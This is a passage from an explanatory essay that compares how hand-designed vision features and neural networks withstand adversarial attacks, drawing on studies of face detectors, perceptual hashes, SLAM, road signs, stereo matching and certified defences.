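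The OCR rule was therefore easy to fool, and the filter kept working because it didn't depend on vision. Reading text is also a different task from recognizing objects, so image spam is only weak evidence about pipelines built from SIFT or HOG.

### Make-up against a face detector

The Viola–Jones face detector, included in the free software library OpenCV, was widely used in 2010. It compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, for example checking whether the area around the eyes is darker than the cheeks. Researchers specified the kind of comparison, and training selected the useful comparisons. A candidate face has to pass all 20 to 25 stages of these tests to be detected, so an attacker only has to make it fail one stage.

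Adam Harvey, then a master's student at New York University, set out to hide faces from a face detector using hair and make-up. In *CV Dazzle*, he explains that he first used a genetic algorithm to find the images that the detector scored as the best faces. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a similar search on neural networks. Harvey then designed bold patterns that reversed the expected light and dark areas. He made them conspicuous on purpose, because he wanted the wearer to look fashionable to people while the computer failed to detect a face.

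Harvey lists results for five designs against four versions of the detector. The designs worked in 19 of the 20 combinations, all except the first design against the version for faces in profile. These results are less impressive than they look because the photographs are posed like passport pictures, so a profile detector might well have missed the faces without make-up. Harvey lists no results for the same models with bare faces, and he warns that different lighting could change the outcome.

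According to DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*, the designs in the article also passed tests against Facebook's PhotoTagger, Google's Picasa and eblearn. Because eblearn is a convolutional network library from LeCun's group, the same make-up may have fooled both kinds of system. The magazine gives no success rates.

By about 2016 Viola–Jones had fallen out of use in security systems, and Harvey advised people not to rely on the original designs. He says defeating a detector based on HOG or a convolutional network would take a different design, and in 2020 he made two new designs for networks. His work is good evidence that a determined amateur could defeat a standard hand-designed detector, at least in a still photograph, but it doesn't show whether the detector was easier or harder to defeat than a network.

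### Systems that find copies of a picture

On 12 May 2018, researchers from Renmin University of China told DEF CON's conference in China that they had evaded Google's image search. They had first tested their attacks on the image-search program VisualIndex, removing SIFT keypoints, adding false ones, or doing both. One method surrounded the picture with a patterned frame that was easy to see. The summary of their talk says they succeeded against Google but doesn't give a success rate. They had no access to Google's software, so their success doesn't establish that it relied on SIFT.

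In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) tried a similar approach on four search engines. They built their attack against pHash, a hand-designed method that reduces a picture's coarse pattern of light and dark to a short code. They describe the attack as highly successful on TinEye and Bing and moderately successful on Google and Yandex.

The code pHash produces is a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Online services use two other hand-designed perceptual hashes, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ, to find copies of known illegal images. In *Squint Hard Enough* (2023), Prokos, Fendley and colleagues attacked both. They showed that an attacker could efficiently alter one picture so that its code matched a different picture's, and they also investigated ways to avoid a match. They were particularly worried about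 proposals to use these codes on encrypted messages, where a false match could send someone's private file to the service provider.

Prokos and colleagues attacked only the codes, and a running service may have other checks. Computing the codes with a neural network doesn't solve the problem, either. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026) reports different pictures with exactly the same code in NeuralHash, Apple's neural method, and others with nearly the same code in PhotoDNA.

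Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) give the best comparison of the two kinds of system in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They studied services that store a code for each original picture so that anyone with a copy can look up where it came from. They measured how many copies with ordinary edits each method could find, then attacked 100 product photographs in two ways. One attack was meant to make the system miss a copy, and the other to make an unrelated picture match a stored one.

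| Method | Type | Edited copies found, no attack | Attacked copies missed, limit of 2 steps | False matches forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | Network, trained to find copies | 75.5% | 100% | 100% at 8 steps |
| SSCD | Network, trained to find copies | 71.2% | 100% | 97% at 8 steps |
| DINOv2-S | Network, general purpose | 61.2% | 100% | 36% at 8 steps |
| OpenCLIP | Network, general purpose | 35.6% | 100% | 5% at 8 steps |
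| PDQ | Hand-designed | 49.5% | 22% | 6% at 16 steps |

This comes close to the test needed to assess the parity claim, because the researchers adapted the attack to each method. PDQ did considerably better than the networks, which missed every attacked copy at a limit of 2 steps. PDQ missed 56% at a limit of 4 steps and 97% at 8. Changes computed to fool three of the networks at once, with a limit of 8 steps, didn't fool PDQ at all.

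Other hand-designed codes had much less of an advantage. At 2 steps, pHash missed 74% of the attacked copies and the ISCC Image-Code, an international standard, missed 81%. The ISCC code begins by trimming plain borders, and a faint change to a white background can determine whether it trims them.

Part of PDQ's advantage may also come from a weaker attack. The researchers could follow the networks' gradients directly, but hand-designed codes like PDQ contain steps that block the gradient, so they had to use smooth approximations of those steps. A better approximation might do more damage.

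Kazempourradi and colleagues argue that the copy-finding networks tolerate ordinary edits, and can be steered by an attacker, because their measure of similarity changes smoothly with the pixels. The figures for forced matches fit this explanation, but those for missed copies fit it less well, because OpenCLIP found fewer edited copies than PDQ and still missed every attacked copy.

These results are the strongest evidence so far that fooling a hand-designed system can require a larger change to the image than fooling a network does. But PDQ, like the SIFT search systems, only has to find copies of a photograph, so these results don't show that a SIFT or HOG pipeline for naming objects would have been as hard to fool.

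### Robots that navigate by matching corners

Hand-designed features are still common in visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which lets a robot or car use its camera to work out where it is. A typical program finds corners and other distinctive points in each video frame, matches them with points in earlier frames, discards matches that disagree with most of the others, and uses the rest to calculate how the camera moved.

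The optical flow experiments left open whether a repeating pattern could mislead a hand-designed matching method. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, found that it can mislead SLAM. They first put a pattern of identical marks beside a road and drove past it running ORB-SLAM2, a widely used open-source program. The program matched points elsewhere in the scene correctly but confused the marks with one another. They then blended similar patterns into advertising posters and tested them on a vehicle, on robots and on four public datasets. In the worst case, the position error rose by 713%.

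Chen and colleagues call the patterns unnoticeable, meaning that the result looks like an ordinary poster. A driver could see the poster clearly without suspecting it. This is a much looser requirement than limiting the change in each pixel to a few steps.

The rest of a SLAM program can also undo some of the damage. Xu, Deng and colleagues, in *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, point out that these programs spread their chosen points across the picture and filter out suspicious ones, so many of the false points in a single patch have no effect. Later calculations may also correct a brief mistake. The researchers therefore searched a robot's whole route for the places where false points would do the most harm. They report that their attacks worked better than earlier ones on three SLAM programs, and they also tested the attacks on a physical robot. Zhang and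 Mori, in *DAP*, misled a similar system with a moving pattern, but only in simulation.

These experiments show that hand-designed features are open to attack even in programs with built-in protection against bad matches. The researchers ran open-source software on their own equipment, so it is unclear whether the same attacks would work on a commercial robot.

### Stickers on road signs

Physical attacks on neural vision have often looked alarming in research papers. For example, three published attacks used stickers to hide road signs from detection networks, and worked an average of 51.6% of the time on networks they weren't designed for. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt all three and tested them on four recent car models from popular brands.

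The researchers drove each car towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign in an empty rooftop car park, at 5 mph and in bright sunlight. Every car recognized the signs it supported when they had no stickers. They then tested 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, three times each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car, for an overall success rate of 6.67%.

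The attacks may have failed partly because three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in 90% of the camera's views. If the camera gets 20 independent views as the car approaches, the sticker has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign in all of them. Successive video frames are similar, so they aren't independent, but a single clear view can still defeat the attack.

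However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without this kind of memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The manufacturers keep their software secret, so Wang and colleagues had to design the stickers using publicly available networks. Their results therefore don't show how well the cars would resist an attacker with full access to the software. All four cars probably use neural networks, but we can't be certain.

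This study is unusual because it reports so many failures. One of the three attacks had originally worked in a demonstration on an unnamed commercial car, but it didn't work on any of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested. The Google demonstration at DEF CON was also a success against a single product, with no published count of failed attempts, so the attack may have failed on most of the pictures tried.

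## Whether better design or training removes the weakness

Skeptics who called neural networks unprincipled implied that a vision system built on mathematical principles would be more reliable. Researchers have since put several carefully designed, fixed stages in front of learned ones and tested the resulting systems with adversarial attacks. Others have kept the same design and changed the training.

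To judge any of these defences, we need to know whether the attacker took the defence into account. Some designs hide the gradient, as visual words do, and others obscure it with noise, so an ordinary attack may fail where one adapted to the design would succeed.

### Features with a proof

The best candidate for a principled system was available before AlexNet. In *Group Invariant Scattering*, the mathematician Stéphane Mallat (2011) described the scattering transform, which measures images without learned filters. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, Bruna and Mallat (2012) presented it as a convolutional network that researchers could analyse. They complained that the number of layers and the kind of pooling in ordinary networks were chosen mostly through "numerical experimentations that require significant expertise".

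The filters are wavelets, which are short ripples that fade out at both ends. The transform slides wavelets of several sizes and orientations across the image, keeps only the strength of each response, and averages the strengths over a window. With suitable wavelets, this first round gives much the same measurements as SIFT. Averaging loses fine detail, so a second round applies more wavelets to the map of strengths before averaging it. A second-round measurement has the form

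S(x) = ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

where ⋆ means sliding a filter across an image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, and φ is the averaging window. Bruna and Mallat showed two very different images with the same first-round measurements, much like the HOG impostors of Tatu and colleagues. The second round told them apart.

Mallat proved two limits on how much the full list of measurements, Φ(x), can change. The first applies to any two images:

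‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖

A change to the pixels therefore can't grow on its way through the transform. The second limit applies to warping. If we print a picture on a rubber sheet and move each point u by a small amount τ(u), then

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_τ)‖ ≤ C‖x‖(max |∇τ| + max |Hτ|)

where x_τ is the warped picture, ∇τ is how quickly the movement varies from point to point, Hτ is how quickly that rate itself varies, and C is a constant. If the whole picture shifts by the same amount, both terms are zero. If it stretches evenly by 2%, the first term is 0.02 and the second is zero, so the measurements change by at most 2% of C‖x‖. The Fourier transform, an older way of describing an image by its ripples, has no such limit, because a slight stretch can greatly alter its description of the finest ripples.

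The limit on warping holds even if an opponent chooses the warp, but an adversarial example usually isn't a warp. For instance, moving points around in a patch of sky that is all one colour can't produce faint stripes. Only Mallat's first limit covers an attack that adds such stripes. It corresponds to a stretching factor of at most 1, compared with about 790,000 for AlexNet.

Neither proof covers the classifier that uses the measurements. Suppose a linear classifier gives "dog" a score two points higher than "cat", and the difference between the two lists of weights has a length of 10. An attacker who moves the measurements by 0.2 in the right direction cancels the lead. The transform also can't place photographs of dogs and cats further apart than they were as pixels, so the classifier may need large weights to separate them.

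Attacks computed through the whole system confirm the problem. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) describes a gradient-sign attack on a linear classifier that used scattering measurements of ImageNet photographs. In the published example, the attack changes the classifier's label from tiger cat to magnetic compass. The researchers concluded that a limit of 1 on the features "is not sufficient" with a linear classifier, and suggested that a suitably trained network on top might do better.

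Putting wavelet scattering in front of an ordinary network doesn't remove the weakness. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested this combination on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. It classified 76.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 0.04% when they attacked it with full knowledge of the design and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Fixed filters don't necessarily reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, scattering followed by learned layers recognized 57.0% of photographs on the first guess, compared with 56.9% for AlexNet. When scattering was followed only by a linear classifier, the figure was 17.4%. The learned layers therefore contributed most of the accuracy, and Mallat's proofs don't apply to those layers.

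### A model of the monkey's visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) found that networks whose responses better matched those of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1) were also harder to fool. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, they introduced VOneNet, whose more elaborate front end replaces a network's first layer with a fixed model of V1. Two of the designers, David Cox and James DiCarlo, had worked with Pinto on the crude V1 model of 2008.

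*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the front end, which produces 512 maps using filters whose orientations, sizes and frequencies follow measurements from real neurons. Half of the maps imitate simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The model then adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in neurons.

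Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNets were about as robust as networks trained on adversarial examples, the standard defence. According to Su and Kempe, that result depended on an attack that could change each pixel value by only a sixteenth of the usual limit of 8/255. This is half a step on the 0-to-255 scale, and ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the picture could erase much of the attack.

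Su and Kempe repeated the test on CIFAR-10 at the full 8/255. They used projected gradient descent, averaging ten gradients at every step to reduce the effect of the noise, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which don't need gradients. The table shows the percentage of pictures each system classified correctly.

| First stage and training | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
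|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Scattering without noise | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Scattering with moderate noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Learned filters, trained on adversarial examples | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The noisy systems' better results against AutoAttack are suspicious, because AutoAttack is meant to be the stronger test. The noise presumably interfered with some of its attacks. Since an opponent can use whichever attack works best, the lower figure in each row is the better estimate of worst-case robustness, and even that may be too high.

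By that standard, noisy scattering kept 24.8%, surprisingly close to the adversarially trained network's 26.2%. But noisy scattering got more than half of the unaltered pictures wrong, and an attacker who averaged more than ten gradients might have fooled it more often. The result supports fixed design less strongly than the paper's title suggests.

Design still contributed something. When Su and Kempe replaced the V1 filters with random ones and kept the neuron-like noise, accuracy under projected gradient descent fell from 9.5% to 0.07%. The V1 filters also gave almost no protection without the noise.

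Copying the cortex may also be unnecessary. Many convolutional networks shrink their maps without first blurring them, which breaks a basic rule of signal processing and lets fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* compares two versions of AlexNet, one that reduces this problem and one with the V1 front end. Both were harder to fool than the standard AlexNet, by about the same amount. A skeptic who complained in 2010 that networks ignored well-known principles would have had a point. Following this one helped, though the network still learned its own filters.

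### Matching two views of a street

A classic hand-designed feature has a better chance in stereo matching. Nearby objects appear at slightly different positions in the left and right pictures from a car's two cameras, and software can calculate their distance by measuring that shift at every pixel. Modern systems usually learn the features they use to match the two views. Cheng, Healey and Wu, in *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching* (2021), replaced those learned features with the census transform, an older hand-designed method. In the later stages, a neural network still turns the raw comparisons into a map of distances.

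The census transform compares each pixel with its neighbours and writes 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each that is darker. If the central pixel has a value of 64 and its eight neighbours are 124, 74, 32, 124, 18, 157, 116 and 84, the result is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. To compare two patches, the program counts the positions where their lists differ.

An attacker who can move each pixel by 0.03 of the full range, or about seven whole steps, can raise the centre to 71 and lower the neighbour at 74 to 67, which changes that neighbour's entry from 1 to 0. The other neighbours differ from the centre by at least 20 steps, so their entries stay the same. Like HOG, the census transform is vulnerable in areas of almost uniform brightness, but strong edges are hard to disturb.

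Cheng and colleagues attacked their own system and three fully learned ones on street scenes. In one test, the attacker had to change matching points in both views in the same way, as a painted pattern would. In the other, the attacker could change each view separately. The table shows the share of pixels whose estimated shift was wrong by more than three pixels when the changes were limited to 0.03.

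| System | No attack | Same change in both views | Separate changes | Separate changes, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet, learned features | 0.2% | 54.8% | 89.9% | 4.1% |
| GANet, learned features | 0.1% | 29.9% | 79.1% | 4.4% |
| LEAStereo, learned features | 0.4% | 29.1% | 64.3% | 6.1% |
| Census transform | 0.3% | 2.5% | 16.3% | 7.5% |
| Census transform with learned context | 0.3% | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.0% |

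A network with "learned context" also examines the left picture for clues about areas that are hard to match, such as reflections. Adding this context didn't make the system much easier to fool, and it helped when the attacker could change the views separately. Cheng and colleagues took this as evidence that most of the weakness lay in the learned matching features.

Cheng and colleagues designed their attack with knowledge of the defence. The brighter-or-darker comparison blocks gradients, so they replaced it with a smooth curve when computing the attack. But the curve was so steep that it gives a useful slope only where two pixels are almost equally bright. Elsewhere the slope is so close to zero that a computer will usually round it to zero. A gentler curve might have led to a stronger attack, so the census transform's real advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table.

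Adversarial training nearly closed the gap in the table, but Cheng and colleagues had trained and tested those systems on the same 200 street scenes. On a second collection, with the same change in both views, the adversarially trained networks got between 6.7% and 8.6% of pixels wrong. The census system with learned context got 7.3% wrong without adversarial training and 4.1% with it. On new scenes, the hand-designed feature was about as useful as adversarial training, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

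The census systems resisted conspicuous patches much better than the learned systems did. In ten scenes, patches pushed the three learned systems' error rates to between 4.5% and 9.1%. After adversarial training, their error rates under the patch attack were higher, between 8.6% and 12.0%, while no version of the census system exceeded 1.4%. Training against faint changes had apparently given no protection against a different kind of attack. However, the census system, which uses the older feature, was less accurate on a public leaderboard, with an error of 2.39% compared with 1.65% for the best learned system listed.

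### Birds, beaks and a missing attacker

In *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*, Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023) extended their earlier system for cats and dogs to the harder task of identifying 200 species of bird. Thirteen deep networks process images of the whole bird, its face and parts such as the beak and tail. If their outputs conflict, the system computes SIFT and HOG features for the parts, and random forests (large collections of decision trees) vote on the species.

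The hybrid classified 76.4% of unaltered photographs correctly and 61.2% after the mildest attack. The accuracy of ResNet, a standard network, fell from 57.4% to 13.1%. This comparison favors the hybrid, because Siddique and colleagues computed the attack on the same type of ResNet and never attacked the hybrid as a whole. The hybrid combined thirteen ResNets with a set of random forests, and an attack computed on one network isn't designed to fool that combination.

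VGG and AlexNet are a fairer comparison for the hybrid because they weren't the targets either. Under that attack, VGG kept 84% of its original accuracy, AlexNet 82% and the hybrid 80%. Under a stronger one-step attack, which could change every pixel's value by an easily visible 50, the hybrid kept 54%, AlexNet 45% and VGG 32%. Some of the hybrid's advantage may come from hand-designed features, but it also used far more networks and was trained on labels for individual body parts. Because no attack targeted the full system, the results don't show whether SIFT and HOG add worst-case robustness.

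### Training as a contest

Adversarial training makes the attack part of learning. It looks for weights θ that give a low average loss after an opponent has altered every training image as harmfully as the budget allows:

minimize over θ: average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

Here δ is the opponent's change to the image x, y is the correct label, and f(x + δ; θ) is the network's answer. In practice, the program takes a small batch of images, attacks the current network with several gradient steps, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. It then computes new attacks for the next batch, because the old ones may no longer be the most harmful to the updated network.

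When the allowed change to an image is very small, adversarial training has much the same effect as double backpropagation, the gradient penalty from 1991. With larger changes, the gradient can change between the original image and the altered one, and a full search finds images that fool the network but that the penalty would miss.

If the search takes ten steps, each adjustment of the weights needs about eleven times as much computation as usual. Su and Kempe also note that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. And the search may not find the true maximum, so a network can become resistant to the attack used in training without becoming much harder to fool in other ways.

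Researchers need a common, demanding test of defences. RobustBench, a public benchmark, uses AutoAttack together with attacks adapted to particular defences. It excludes systems with random noise, because such defences often only make gradients harder to follow. The noisy form of VOneNet would therefore not qualify.

Some newer networks withstand attack much better than ordinary convolutional networks, most of which score zero on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. At this budget, RobustBench lists 59.5% accuracy under attack for a network that Carmon and colleagues introduced in 2019. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which lists results from the same benchmark, gives 66.1% for a 2021 network and 71.1% for one that Peng and colleagues published in 2023.

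Peng's network classifies about 93% of unaltered pictures correctly, so an attacker can still turn more than a fifth of all its answers from right to wrong with changes of at most eight steps. Its training also used 50 million artificial pictures, a thousand times as many as the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set, so the skeptics' complaint that networks needed too much data applies even more strongly to adversarial training.

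These results are for tiny pictures in ten categories. They don't show how well training could protect a network that sorts full-size photographs into a thousand categories, and they aren't evidence either way about the large image-and-language models of 2025 and 2026.

### A guarantee for the classifier too

Testing a network after adversarial training can show that known attacks fail, but not that every attack will fail. A certified network comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter its answer for a given picture. Unlike Mallat's proofs, this proof has to cover the classifier as well as the features.

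One way to get a certificate uses the Lipschitz constant, K, which is the most points by which a change of length 1 can reduce the correct label's lead over any other label. If that lead is at least m points, no change shorter than m/K can overturn the answer. With the bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, a ten-point lead would guarantee safety only against changes shorter than about 0.00001. A useful certificate therefore requires training that keeps K small and the lead large.

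Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed another approach in 2019, known as randomized smoothing. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and lets the network vote. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no change shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ isn't related to the scattering transform, but is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed length is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. In practice, the program estimates p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than with certainty.

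The guarantee covers changes only up to a length of 0.58, so it wouldn't rule out the ones that fooled AlexNet in 2013, which had an average length of about 2.5. A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each pixel value by less than half a step.

Under Mallat's first limit, a change can't grow on its way through the scattering transform, so a vote over noisy copies of the transform's measurements would also protect the original picture. With the moderate noise in Su and Kempe's experiment and 99% agreement, the guarantee would cover changes up to a length of about 0.47. The standard attack, which moves every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by eight steps, has a length of about 1.74. Scattering could form part of a certified system, but the guarantee would depend on the vote and would be too small to cover that attack.

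### What fixed features prevent training from changing

We can also train the final classifier of a hand-designed pipeline against an attacker. If φ is the fixed list of SIFT or HOG measurements, the problem becomes

minimize over **w**, b: average of [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(**w** · φ(x + δ) + b, y)]

When the measurements are fixed, as in HOG, training can change only the final weights **w**. If an attacker can easily alter a measurement, training can reduce its weight, but the classifier then loses useful information too. Training can't change how the measurement responds to the pixels. For example, HOG can turn faint stripes in a clear sky into strong edges, and no choice of **w** will prevent that. Training can change a network's filters at every layer, so the network has more ways to become less sensitive without losing accuracy.

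This doesn't prove that a trained network will always end up more robust than a hand-designed pipeline. Designers can revise their features too, and Hsain and colleagues' experiments with larger HOG blocks suggest that some revisions would help. But designers would have to find each improvement by hand, while adversarial training adjusts millions of weights automatically. Although the skeptics regarded learned features as a weakness, being able to relearn them is an advantage when trying to make a system more robust.

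Design helped most where researchers knew a reliable fact about the task. In stereo matching, the same point on a wall usually looks much the same to both cameras, and the census transform uses that fact directly. Optical flow and finding copies of a photograph have similar rules. Nobody has an equally simple rule for recognizing a dog from pixels. Scattering handles small warps and shifts very well, but dogs also differ in breed, pose and the direction they face, and learned layers have to handle those differences.

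Robust training may even produce some of the features that designers copied from biology. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that making networks more robust brought their responses closer to those of neurons in monkeys' V1, including in the fineness of the patterns they responded to. Dapello and colleagues had worked in the opposite direction, starting with V1-like filters in the hope of gaining robustness.
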